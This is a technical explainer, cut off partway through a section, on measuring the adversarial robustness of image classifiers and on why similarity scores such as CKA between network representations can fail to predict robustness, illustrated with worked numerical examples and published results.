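# Representation similarity and input sensitivity as measures of neural network robustness

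## What robustness means and what the measures take as input

A neural network is a function with adjustable weights. Training sets them so that inputs, such as photographs, produce useful outputs, such as the name of the object in the picture. Robustness is the degree to which the outputs stay right when the inputs change in ways that should not matter, such as camera grain, blur, or a faint pattern that someone adds to cause an error. Researchers have known for more than a decade that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate image classifier fail. Networks remain far less robust than human vision, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

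Accuracy on clean (unaltered) test inputs is a poor guide to a network's robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes two networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-28-10, for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the clean test images correctly, and the one hardened against attack 92.44%. When an attacker can change each colour value in an image by up to 8/255 of its range, the ordinary network's accuracy falls to 0.0% and the hardened network's to 67.31%.

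Anyone with the weights of two trained networks can compare their robustness by attacking both and counting the errors. But attacks take computing time, a failed attack is only weak evidence of robustness, and the error counts do not show what inside the networks makes one more robust. It would therefore be useful to know whether measurements inside the networks can predict which one will withstand altered inputs.

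A network computes in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called its activations. For a given input, the activations of one chosen layer form a vector, called the representation of that input. Some internal measures are based on where representations lie, and others on how far they move when the input changes.

### Worst-case and average-case change

A claim of robustness has meaning only for a specified set of input changes. The set that a test allows is called the threat model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as every valid input z within a distance ε of the original x, so it depends heavily on how distance is measured. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. A limit of ε = 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32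 × 32 pixels, three colours) change by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 colour scale. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, and its usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

Neither set of allowed changes contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, well above the limit of 0.5. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the Euclidean limit but is almost sixteen times the L∞ limit. A robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with its threat model, and an internal measure that predicts robustness under one distance may not predict it under the other.

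Robustness also depends on how the input change is chosen. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) separates average-case from worst-case performance. For the average case, it introduces ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) at five severities to a large set of photographs. Corruption robustness is the average, over corruptions c, of the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where f is the classifier, x the input and y the correct label. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's accuracy under the worst small change, tailored to that particular classifier.

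*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the average-case idea to the neighbourhood of a single input. It defines "probabilistic robustness" as the probability that f(x + δ) = y when δ is a random change within a fixed radius. An input can score 99.9% on this measure and still fail the worst-case test, because one harmful change is enough to fail it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) recounts earlier proofs that networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. Across the 229 trained models in *PRBench*, training against attacks usually improved both kinds of robustness. Training against random changes kept clean accuracy higher but provided less resistance to attack.

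### Gradients, Jacobians and the distance to the boundary

A classifier with two inputs shows why random and chosen changes differ so much. Let its score be f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The classifier outputs "yes" when the score is positive and "no" when it is negative. The gradient, (3, 4), lists how fast the score changes with each input. Its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, is the fastest the score can change per unit of Euclidean distance.

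At the input (2, 1) the score is 5. If the score can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, the input must move at least one unit before the score reaches zero. One unit is enough if the input moves against the gradient. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) gives (1.4, 0.2), where the score is 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0, and any further step in that direction changes the answer.

The general argument is just as short. Write a linear score as f(x) = w·x + b, so that w is its gradient. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, and w·δ can never exceed ‖w‖‖δ‖ in size, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. To bring the score to zero, ‖w‖‖δ‖ must be at least |f(x)|. Hence

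smallest Euclidean change = |f(x)| / ‖w‖,

and a change parallel to w attains it. For a per-pixel limit the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute entries of w, which in the example gives 5/7, or about 0.71 per input.

The formula divides the score by the size of the gradient, so a steep gradient indicates fragility only relative to the size of the score. Multiplying the whole score by ten also multiplies the gradient by ten, but it doesn't change any decision or distance.

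The linear case also explains why an attack moves a score further than random noise of the same length. With d inputs, random noise of Euclidean length r typically moves a linear score with weights w by about r‖w‖/√d, while the worst change of that length moves it by r‖w‖. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so noise would have to be about 55 times as long as the worst change for its typical effect to match.

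Although real networks are not linear, a smooth score is almost linear close to any one input. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) therefore replaces the score with its linear approximation, takes the step the formula gives, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With several classes, the numerator is the gap between the predicted class's score and a rival's, and the denominator is the length of the difference between their gradients. The closest rival is the one with the smallest ratio, which need not be the runner-up in score. For example, a runner-up with a gap of 2 and a gradient difference of length 1 has its boundary at distance 2, while a rival with a gap of 3 and a gradient difference of length 6 has its boundary at distance 0.5. For a real network, the change this procedure finds is small but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

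Each component of a representation has its own gradient, and the Jacobian stacks these gradients as the rows of a matrix. Suppose a layer turns (x₁, x₂) into the two activations 3x₁ + 4x₂ and x₁x₂. At (2, 1) its Jacobian has the rows (3, 4) and (1, 2). Raising x₁ by 0.01 moves the representation by (0.03, 0.01), and raising x₂ by the same amount moves it by (0.04, 0.02). The second row would be different at another input, so the Jacobian depends on the input as well as the network. For a layer of 512 units and a CIFAR-10 image, the Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries, so getting a usable number means summarising them.

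### How attacks estimate robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the threat model. The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the clean image and computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answer is) with respect to the pixels. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the allowed range, and repeats.

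Testing with PGD alone can make a network look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein attribute this to PGD's fixed step size and to the common cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes per image without using gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

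Using several different attacks can expose weaknesses that a single attack misses. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the PGD version with cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under the full AutoAttack suite. Of 49 published defences without random components, 48 were less robust under AutoAttack than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), though Croce and Hein presented it as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack.

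Even a strong suite of attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When every attack on an image fails, the search may have missed a harmful change, and the image then wrongly counts as safe. A better attack can lower the estimate but never raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out early, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the most harmful example.

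This has changed rankings. Adding the MeanSparse modification to an already hardened network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the modification lowered the figure to 73.10%, erasing the apparent gain. Another model on the leaderboard fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after extra restarts of two attacks. RobustBench therefore records the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks by AutoAttack alone and still puts the MeanSparse model first. Gaps of one or two percentage points between models are weak evidence for judging an internal measure.

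### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training picks the weights θ that minimise the average task loss on clean inputs and asks for nothing else. Papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Adversarial training puts an attack inside the loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, the aim is

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss. The inner maximum stands for the attacker and the outer minimum for the trainer. In practice a few steps of PGD approximate the inner part, and the network then learns from the altered images.

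Variants of adversarial training differ mostly in the loss, and Zhang and colleagues describe the common ones. Plain PGD training uses the cross-entropy loss on altered inputs. TRADES combines the loss on clean inputs with a penalty for disagreement between the network's predictions on the clean and altered versions. MART combines the loss on altered inputs with a similar penalty, weighted more heavily for examples the network gets wrong.

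Hardening usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared 96 hardened CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found the hardened models 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. Hardened networks often differ in training data too. The one in the opening pair, for example, was also trained on 20 million synthetic images. An internal measure that distinguishes hardened networks from ordinary ones could therefore be responding to differences in clean accuracy or training data rather than robustness.

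### What each family of measures takes in

Many internal measures start from an activation matrix, which holds a layer's representations of a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. For example, 10,000 test images and a layer of 512 units give a 10,000 × 512 matrix. If the layer produces a grid of activations for each input, as in most image networks, the grid is first flattened into a row. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representational similarity measure as a function that takes two activation matrices and returns a score. The two layers may differ in width, but each row must come from the same input in both matrices.

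Klabunde and colleagues distinguish representational similarity from functional similarity, which compares outputs, and warn that similar-looking representations can still lead to different outputs. Robust accuracy is measured from a model's outputs on altered inputs, whereas an activation matrix of clean inputs records internal activations and includes no response to altered inputs.

Other measures need only one model. Salvatore and colleagues estimate how many dimensions a set of points occupies, where the points are either inputs or representations. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, estimates the size of the Jacobian by changing an input slightly and measuring how far the representation moves. Rajput also computes a class-layout ratio, the Trajectory Deviation Index (TDI), which needs the label of every input.

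| Family | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Activation matrices of two models on the same inputs; no labels or derivatives | One score for the pair; for CKA, from 0 to 1 |
| Dimension estimates, such as the participation ratio | One cloud of points, either inputs or representations | An effective number of directions in which the points vary |
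| Sensitivity measures, such as the size of the Jacobian | One model, with its derivatives at chosen inputs or its responses to altered inputs | The strength of the response to small input changes, overall or in a given direction |
| Class-layout ratios, such as TDI | One model's representations, with class labels | Mean distance between representations within a class, divided by mean distance between class centres |

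## How CKA is computed and why it can miss a difference in robustness

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is probably the most popular score for comparing the representations of two networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for this use because earlier scores were poor at matching layers. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, then found the most similar layer in the other copies for each layer. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best score based on canonical correlation analysis, an older statistical method.

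A measure that can match layers may not distinguish a robust network from a fragile one. Two models can have a CKA score close to 1 even though one fails under an input change ten times smaller than it takes to make the other fail.

### Linear CKA by hand

Linear CKA starts from two activation matrices, X and Y, with the same inputs in the same rows. The calculation has three steps.

1. Centre the columns, by subtracting from each column its own mean.
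2. Form the products XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX. Each entry of YᵀX takes one unit from each network, multiplies their activations input by input, and adds up the results.
3. Normalise:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Here are two small networks, each with a layer of two units, and their activations for four inputs:

| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 1, centred | Network 2, centred |
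|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (3, 2) | (7, 3) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| b | (1, 2) | (3, 3) | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| c | (2, 3) | (5, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| d | (2, 1) | (5, 2) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

All three products are diagonal. XᵀX has diagonal entries 2 and 2, so its norm is √8, or about 2.83. YᵀY has 8 and 2, so its norm is √68, or about 8.25. YᵀX has 4 and 2, whose squares add up to 20. The CKA score is 20 / (2.83 × 8.25), or about 0.86.

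Kornblith and colleagues show that the same 20 is also a sum over all pairs of inputs, including each input with itself. Each term is the dot product of the pair's centred rows in network 1 multiplied by the dot product of the same pair's centred rows in network 2. For a and b, these dot products are −1 and −4. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two networks' lists of pairwise dot products. It equals 1 when the lists are proportional, which means that both networks arrange the inputs in the same way.

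Three kinds of change do not affect the CKA score. Rotating or reflecting a representation, which includes reordering its units, preserves all the dot products. If every activation is multiplied by the same number, that factor cancels in the normalisation. If a constant is added to a column, centring removes it. These invariances are not a problem when comparing robustness, because the next layer's weights can undo each change. For example, doubling one layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, attacked or not.

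Stretching a single direction does change the score. Network 2 is network 1 with its first axis stretched by a factor of two, and that alone lowers CKA from 1 to 0.86. Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to be sensitive to stretching because a score that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as inputs, which makes it useless for wide layers. They also found that the directions of largest variance are similar across networks with different starting weights, and a score that ignored stretching would discard this information.

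But keeping the scale means that large directions dominate. In terms of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which a representation varies most, second most and so on), the formula becomes

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²).

Here λᵢ is proportional to the variance of network 1 along its i-th component, and uᵢ is the unit-length pattern of that component across the inputs; μⱼ and vⱼ are the corresponding quantities for network 2. If both networks share a component that has a tenth of the leading component's variance in each, it adds only a hundredth as much to the sum.

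CKA estimates from a limited number of inputs are also biased upward, because the standard calculation compares each input with itself as well as with the others. If two layers of p units held only independent random numbers for n inputs, their CKA should be 0, but the formula gives about p / (p + n). With 10,000 images, that is 0.05 for a layer of 512 units and 0.87 for a convolutional layer that flattens to 65,536. The error is usually smaller for real activations, which are far from random. For wide layers, the survey by Klabunde and colleagues points to a corrected estimator that leaves out the self-comparisons, but Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no correction can remove the bias of CKA entirely.

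Nonlinear versions of CKA replace the dot product with another function of two representations, usually the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which decreases as the distance between them grows. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the RBF and linear versions in most experiments, and most later work uses linear CKA.

### Procrustes distance, shared neighbours and topology

Other scores compare different aspects of the same two activation matrices. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) use three of them alongside CKA in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*. Like CKA, the versions they use ignore rotation, uniform scaling and shifts.

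Procrustes distance measures the gap that remains after rotating or reflecting one cloud of representations to bring it as close as possible to the other. It is the smallest value of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all orthogonal matrices Q. If X and Y are centred and have Frobenius norm 1, the distance ranges from 0 for identical shapes to √2 (about 1.41). It is 0.32 in the four-input example. Like CKA, Procrustes distance reflects the overall shape of the cloud, but it gives more weight to directions in which the representations vary little.

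Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity compares each input's k nearest neighbours in two representations, often with k = 10. For each input, it divides the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share five inputs give 5/15, or 0.33. The score is the average over all inputs. It detects changes in which inputs are close together, even when the overall shape hardly changes, but it does not measure how far apart distant groups are.

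*Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure of the same name, RTD, which compares how points join into clusters in two representations. RTD measures the distance between every pair of inputs in each representation and puts the two sets of distances on a common scale. It then builds two graphs by linking all pairs closer than some threshold. One graph uses one network's distances, and the other uses the smaller of the two networks' distances for each pair. As the threshold rises, separate pieces of each graph merge, and over some ranges of the threshold the two graphs have different numbers of pieces. RTD adds up the lengths of those ranges and averages the total over random subsets of the inputs. Zero means no discrepancy, and there is no fixed upper limit.

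### A score of 0.99 and a tenfold difference in robustness

Suppose that every input has two independent coordinates with mean zero. The first, x₁, has a standard deviation of 1, and the second, x₂, only 0.01. Two models each produce one number:

A(x) = x₁
B(x) = x₁ + 10x₂.

Both answer "yes" when their number is positive.

With one unit per model, linear CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two outputs. A has variance 1, and B has variance 1 + 10² × 0.01² = 1.01. Their covariance is 1 because x₂ is independent of x₁, so CKA is 1² / (1 × 1.01), or about 0.99. Both outputs are one-dimensional, so counting dimensions does not distinguish the models either.

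The gradients are very different. A's is (1, 0), with length 1. B's is (1, 10), with length √101, or about 10.05. At the input (1, 0) both models output 1. Dividing each score by the length of its gradient gives the smallest Euclidean change that flips the answer, which is 1 for A and 0.0995 for B. The change that flips B is (−0.0099, −0.099), almost all of it in x₂. (If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the distances are 1 and 1/11.)

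Robust accuracy also shows the gap. If both coordinates follow a normal distribution and "yes" is correct whenever x₁ is positive, A is always right on clean inputs and B is right 96.8% of the time. When an attacker can move each input by up to 0.5, A stays right on the 61.7% of inputs where x₁ is more than 0.5 from zero. B stays right only if its output is larger than about 5 in absolute value, which is true of fewer than one input in a million.

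If x₂ is always exactly 0 in the test set, the two models produce the same column of numbers, so no formula that uses only these columns can distinguish them. CKA is exactly 1, the Procrustes distance and RTD are both 0, and every list of neighbours is the same. But B's gradient is still (1, 10), and its answer at (1, 0) still flips when the input changes by 0.0995.

When x₂ does vary, the choice of score matters more. The Procrustes distance between A and B is about 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1.41, so they are also nearly the same by this measure. But with 10,000 inputs and neighbours chosen by plain distance, their Jaccard similarity is close to zero. An input's ten nearest neighbours in A typically lie within a few thousandths of it, while in B the term 10x₂ shifts each output by about 0.1, which is enough to replace nearly all of those neighbours.

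A third model shows that Jaccard similarity isn't a warning sign of fragility. The model C(x) = x₁ + x₃ uses an additional coordinate x₃, which is independent of the others and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The term x₃ varies exactly as much as 10x₂ does, so the outputs of A and C are statistically indistinguishable from the outputs of A and B. CKA, Procrustes distance, Jaccard similarity and RTD therefore each have the same expected value for both pairs. But C's gradient has length √2, and at the same point its answer flips only after a change of 0.71, seven times the change needed for B.

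Even a low CKA score would have shown only that the two models' representations differed, not which model was fragile, because CKA(A, B) equals CKA(B, A).

### What a sample of activations leaves open

An activation matrix records a layer's outputs for a list of inputs. Sensitivity depends on how those outputs change when an input is perturbed, which the matrix doesn't record.

CKA can miss differences in how two functions behave between the test inputs, because it uses only their values at those inputs. Suppose the test inputs are whole numbers and the functions are f(x) = x and g(x) = x + sin(2πx). The sine is zero at every whole number, so f and g agree on the entire test set and CKA is 1. At those same points, however, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is 1 + 2π, or about 7.3. Multiplying the sine by a larger constant can make the slope of g arbitrarily steep there without changing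 its values on the test set, so CKA stays at 1.

The other is along directions that the data barely use, as in the two-coordinate example. Suppose in general that B is x₁ + g·x₂ and that x₂ has standard deviation σ. Then

CKA = 1 / (1 + g²σ²).

The score depends on the gain g only through the product gσ, while the flip distance at (1, 0) is 1/√(1 + g²). If σ shrinks to 0.001 and g grows to 100, CKA is still 0.99, but B's answer flips after a change of 0.01. So no CKA threshold, however close to 1, guarantees that two models have similar robustness. The same difference in robustness can occur with a CKA above 0.999 or 0.9999 if the data vary even less along the direction that B amplifies.

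Photographs vary very little along many directions in pixel space. For example, neighbouring pixels in a natural image tend to have similar colours, so a fine checkerboard pattern of alternating brighter and darker pixels accounts for very little of the variation between images. An attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8/255 can still add this pattern at the full 8/255.

Using a million draws of (x₁, x₂) instead of a thousand would not help, because the true CKA for that input distribution is 0.99 and more draws only estimate it more precisely. Xiong and colleagues define the similarity of two systems relative to a distribution of inputs, and in this example the CKA depends heavily on that distribution. If x₂ had a standard deviation of 1, the variance of B would be 101 and the CKA of the same two models would be 1/101, or about 0.01.

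Better estimation doesn't solve this problem either. Xiong and colleagues study the centered kernel distance, which is the distance between the two networks' centred tables of dot products, without CKA's normalisation. Its square has an unbiased estimator, and the bound on that estimator's error shrinks as inputs and units are added, at a rate that does not depend on the number of input dimensions. But for A and B the squared distance is 1² + 1.01² − 2, or about 0.02, compared with about 1 for each model's own squared term, so even an accurate estimate would be small.

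Comparing the models on altered inputs can expose the difference in robustness, but someone must first choose which alterations to try, which removes part of CKA's appeal. In the example, adding random noise with standard deviation 0.01 to each coordinate lowers CKA only from 0.990 to 0.980. The change that flips B's prediction moves x₂ by ten times its standard deviation. Changes like that are found by following the gradient, which already involves measuring sensitivity.

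### The missing small components

CKA can also miss information that is present in the activations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed this on BERT, a language model whose base version has 768 units per layer. They took the last layer's representations of a set of sentences, deleted principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest, and compared the reduced representation with the original after each deletion.

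Ding and colleagues counted a deletion as detectable once it produced a larger distance than the one between BERT models that differed only in their random seed. To find out when the deletions began to matter, they trained a linear classifier on the representations to decide whether a film review was positive or negative, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Accuracy of the linear classifier, starting from 80% |
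|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | about 55% | 75% |

CKA changed by more than the ordinary difference between seeds only when about two dozen of the 768 components remained. By then, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted canonical correlation, a variant of the older method, detected the change sooner but was too sensitive to the random seed. Under this measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network.

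An example with two components shows why. Suppose the singular values of a representation (the square roots of the λ in the earlier formula) are 10 and 1, and the smaller component is deleted. CKA depends on the fourth powers of the singular values, so it equals 10² / √(10⁴ + 1⁴), or 0.99995, and the CKA distance, 1 − CKA, is 0.00005. The squared Procrustes distance is 0.0099, about 200 times as large. Ding and colleagues suggest that CKA probably tracked errors on unfamiliar data poorly in their wider tests because it depends so heavily on the largest singular values.

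The deletion experiment measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on clean text and involved no attacks. It bears on robustness because a strong response to an input direction that the data rarely use tends to add little or no variance to the clean activations. In the two-coordinate example, it accounted for one percent of B's total variance. CKA gives such small contributions the least weight.

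### Low scores for networks that behave alike

CKA can also make the opposite error and give a low similarity score to two equally robust models. If model A gains a second unit, 300x₂, that the rest of the model ignores, its answer to every input stays the same, and so does its robust accuracy under any threat model. But the new unit has a standard deviation of 3 and dominates the representation, so the CKA between A and its extended copy is 1 / √(1² + 9²), or 0.11. By this score, the copy is far less similar to A than B is, although the copy behaves identically to A and B is ten times easier to fool.

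Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out a general version. Take a set of representations, leave a share ρ of the points (at most half) where they are, and move all the others by a distance c in one common direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original set and the altered set approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / s] × √PR,

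where m is the mean of the points that stayed, s is the average squared length of all the points, and PR is the participation ratio, a count of the directions that carry variance. The lengths and the count come from the original, centred set.

The formula also covers the case of a single outlier. Shifting every point by the same amount doesn't change CKA, so moving 9,999 points away from one is equivalent to moving that one away from the rest. If the lone point has average squared length and the participation ratio is 10, CKA falls from 1 toward about 0.0001 × √10, or 0.0003, as the point moves farther away.

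In an artificial test, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions, then moved one cube away without changing the arrangement of points within either cube. The cubes remained separate, but linear CKA fell below 0.2, and so did RBF CKA at its usual settings. RBF CKA was unaffected when its kernel responded only to short distances, but that setting found the right layer only 80.6% of the time in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test.

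Davari and colleagues then used a trained CIFAR-10 network's representations of 10,000 images, taken from the last layer before the output. A linear classifier separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They moved one group of points in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's dividing planes, so it remained equally accurate, but CKA between the original and altered representations dropped quickly towards 0. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but it had to be moved much farther.

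The researchers moved the points by hand in these tests, but in another they used training to move them. Starting from a network with 85.9% accuracy, they continued training it to keep its outputs the same while pushing the CKA scores between its layers towards a chosen pattern. Accuracy was 85.5% after they raised the similarity of all pairs of layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They could also make the table of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a sword while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. In the network with raised scores, part of a single class had moved far away from everything else, which is the kind of change the theorem describes, although the training aims did not specify it.

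CKA can also be high between dissimilar networks. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and with an untrained one. In the early layers, CKA was fairly high for both pairs, although the filters looked entirely different and were not equally useful for a linear classifier.

These results concern only clean accuracy, because Davari and colleagues did not attack the altered networks, and a network can lose robustness while keeping its outputs on clean images. In the example with the ignored unit, robustness is also unchanged, because the outputs agree on every possible input. It is less clear how often such shifts arise in ordinary training. They do occur, as Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which a few dominant images accounted for the high CKA between late layers of large networks. Davari and colleagues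 also say that many applications may never encounter the problematic cases. They are most wary of comparing models whose training history is unknown, which is usually the situation when someone compares downloaded checkpoints for robustness.

CKA can therefore err in both directions. Two models can score near 1 and differ greatly in robustness, or score near 0 and be equally robust. Before interpreting a low score as a difference between the models, it is worth plotting the leading principal components or recalculating CKA without the most extreme inputs. No such check exists for a high score, because the matrices used to compute CKA don't contain the missing information.

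### What a high score implies about linear readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give a high CKA score an exact meaning in terms of linear readouts. A linear readout uses a weighted sum of a representation's units to predict some quantity, such as the brightness of an image or whether the image contains a dog.

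The argument starts with a target z that assigns one number to each of M inputs. Fit the weights w to the centred matrix X by maximising

(1/M) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²,

which rewards agreement with the target and penalises large weights. The best weights are Xᵀz / (Mb), so the readout is XXᵀz / (Mb). Do the same for Y, and take the dot product of the two readouts as a measure of their agreement. Now average over random targets whose values are uncorrelated from one input to the next and have equal variance. Work out the same average for each network with itself, multiply those two averages together and take the square root. The average for the pair, divided by that root, is exactly linear CKA.

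In the four-input example, one possible target separates a from b with the values (1, −1, 0, 0). Leaving out constants, network 1's readout is (2, −2, 0, 0) and network 2's is (8, −8, 0, 0), so their dot product is 32. For a target that separates c from d, both readouts are (0, 0, 2, −2) and the dot product is 8. The first task counts four times as much because network 2 stretched that axis. Large components dominate CKA for the same reason. They can be read out with smaller weights, so a penalty on large weights affects them least.

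So a CKA near 1 means that optimal readouts from the two networks agree closely on these inputs, on average over random tasks. It makes no promise about any particular task. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst agreement over all tasks, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KL + LK)/2, where K and L are the two networks' scaled tables of dot products. Someone who cares about one task can compute the agreement for that target directly. (The worst case here is a choice of task. It has nothing to do with an attacker's choice of input.)

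Procrustes distance is a stricter test of whether two networks represent the same inputs alike. Harvey and colleagues prove that when it is small, the average distance between readouts must be small too. The converse can fail if the two tables of dot products differ in many directions at once, because many small discrepancies can add up to a clearly different shape while having little effect on each random readout. For example, suppose each table is scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and the average squared distance between readouts is 0.01. If the difference between the tables has a participation ratio of 2, the Procrustes distance is at most 0.38. If the participation ratio is 100, the distance can be as large as 1, out of a possible 1.41.

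Both guarantees hold only for the inputs in the matrices. Separate readouts fitted to A's and B's outputs give nearly the same values on ordinary draws of x₁ and x₂. But changing x₂ by 0.1 leaves A's output unchanged and moves B's by one unit.

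## What similarity scores show when robust and ordinary models are compared

A CKA score compares two models on one set of inputs, so the choice of inputs limits what it can show about a robust and an ordinary model. Most researchers have used clean test images. Some have instead given one model test images before and after an attack, and others have built new images that one model can barely distinguish from the originals. CKA comes closer to measuring robustness when the inputs are altered, because the score then partly depends on how a model responds to a change.

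### Clean test images

CKA can detect the effects of adversarial training even on clean images. In *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) trained two WideResNet-28-10 models on CIFAR-10, one with standard training and the other against PGD attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. The standard model correctly classified 94.9% of the clean test images and 0% of the attacked ones, while the adversarially trained model correctly classified 87.6% and 44.2%. On clean images, CKA between the two models was very low, although they shared an architecture and a training dataset. The result was similar on two subsets of ImageNet.

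A low similarity score means little without a baseline, because networks can also differ through their random starting weights. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, measured this baseline for ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, on CIFAR-10. In the layer before the output, two ordinary copies with different starting weights had a CKA of 0.967, and two adversarially trained copies had a CKA of 0.937. An ordinary copy and an adversarially trained copy had a CKA of only 0.536. Adversarial training therefore changed the representation much more than new starting weights did.

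But the two ordinary copies were at least as alike as the two hardened ones, so a high score doesn't show whether a pair is robust or fragile. Using CKA as a test would require a reference model of known robustness, and the score would have to fall steadily as the gap in robustness between the two models grew. In a small check of this, Nanda and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with one trained against the usual ten-step attack and one trained against a weaker, one-step attack. Against input changes of Euclidean length up to 1, the three had robust accuracies of 0%, 51.5% and 34.6%, respectively.

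| Pair | CKA | Gap in robust accuracy (points) | Gap in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step and one-step training | 0.89 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| One-step and standard training | 0.64 | 34.6 | 7.8 |
| Ten-step and standard training | 0.56 | 51.5 | 14.6 |

CKA falls as the gap in robust accuracy widens. But the gap in clean accuracy widens in the same order, and three models are too few to tell which gap explains the fall in CKA.

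Cianfarani and colleagues also compared the layers within each network. In ordinary networks, layers resembled their neighbours and formed distinct blocks. In hardened networks, even distant layers had similar representations, and the blocks nearly disappeared. The effect grew with the strength of the attack used in training but changed little even in much wider networks. This pattern is not a reliable sign of robustness in a single model, because the Christmas-tree experiment by Davari and colleagues showed that a network can be trained to produce almost any such pattern.

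CKA was less informative about which attacks a network could resist. When Cianfarani and colleagues compared a network hardened against L∞ changes with one hardened against L2 changes, the table of layer similarities looked strikingly like the table for two networks hardened against the same attack. Such a table therefore cannot show whether a network is robust under a particular threat model.

### Whether robust models converge

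In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) reported that networks with different architectures become more alike as their adversarial robustness increases. They concluded that robust networks tend toward a universal set of representations. If all robust models shared one representation, a model's similarity to a known robust model would be good evidence of its own robustness.

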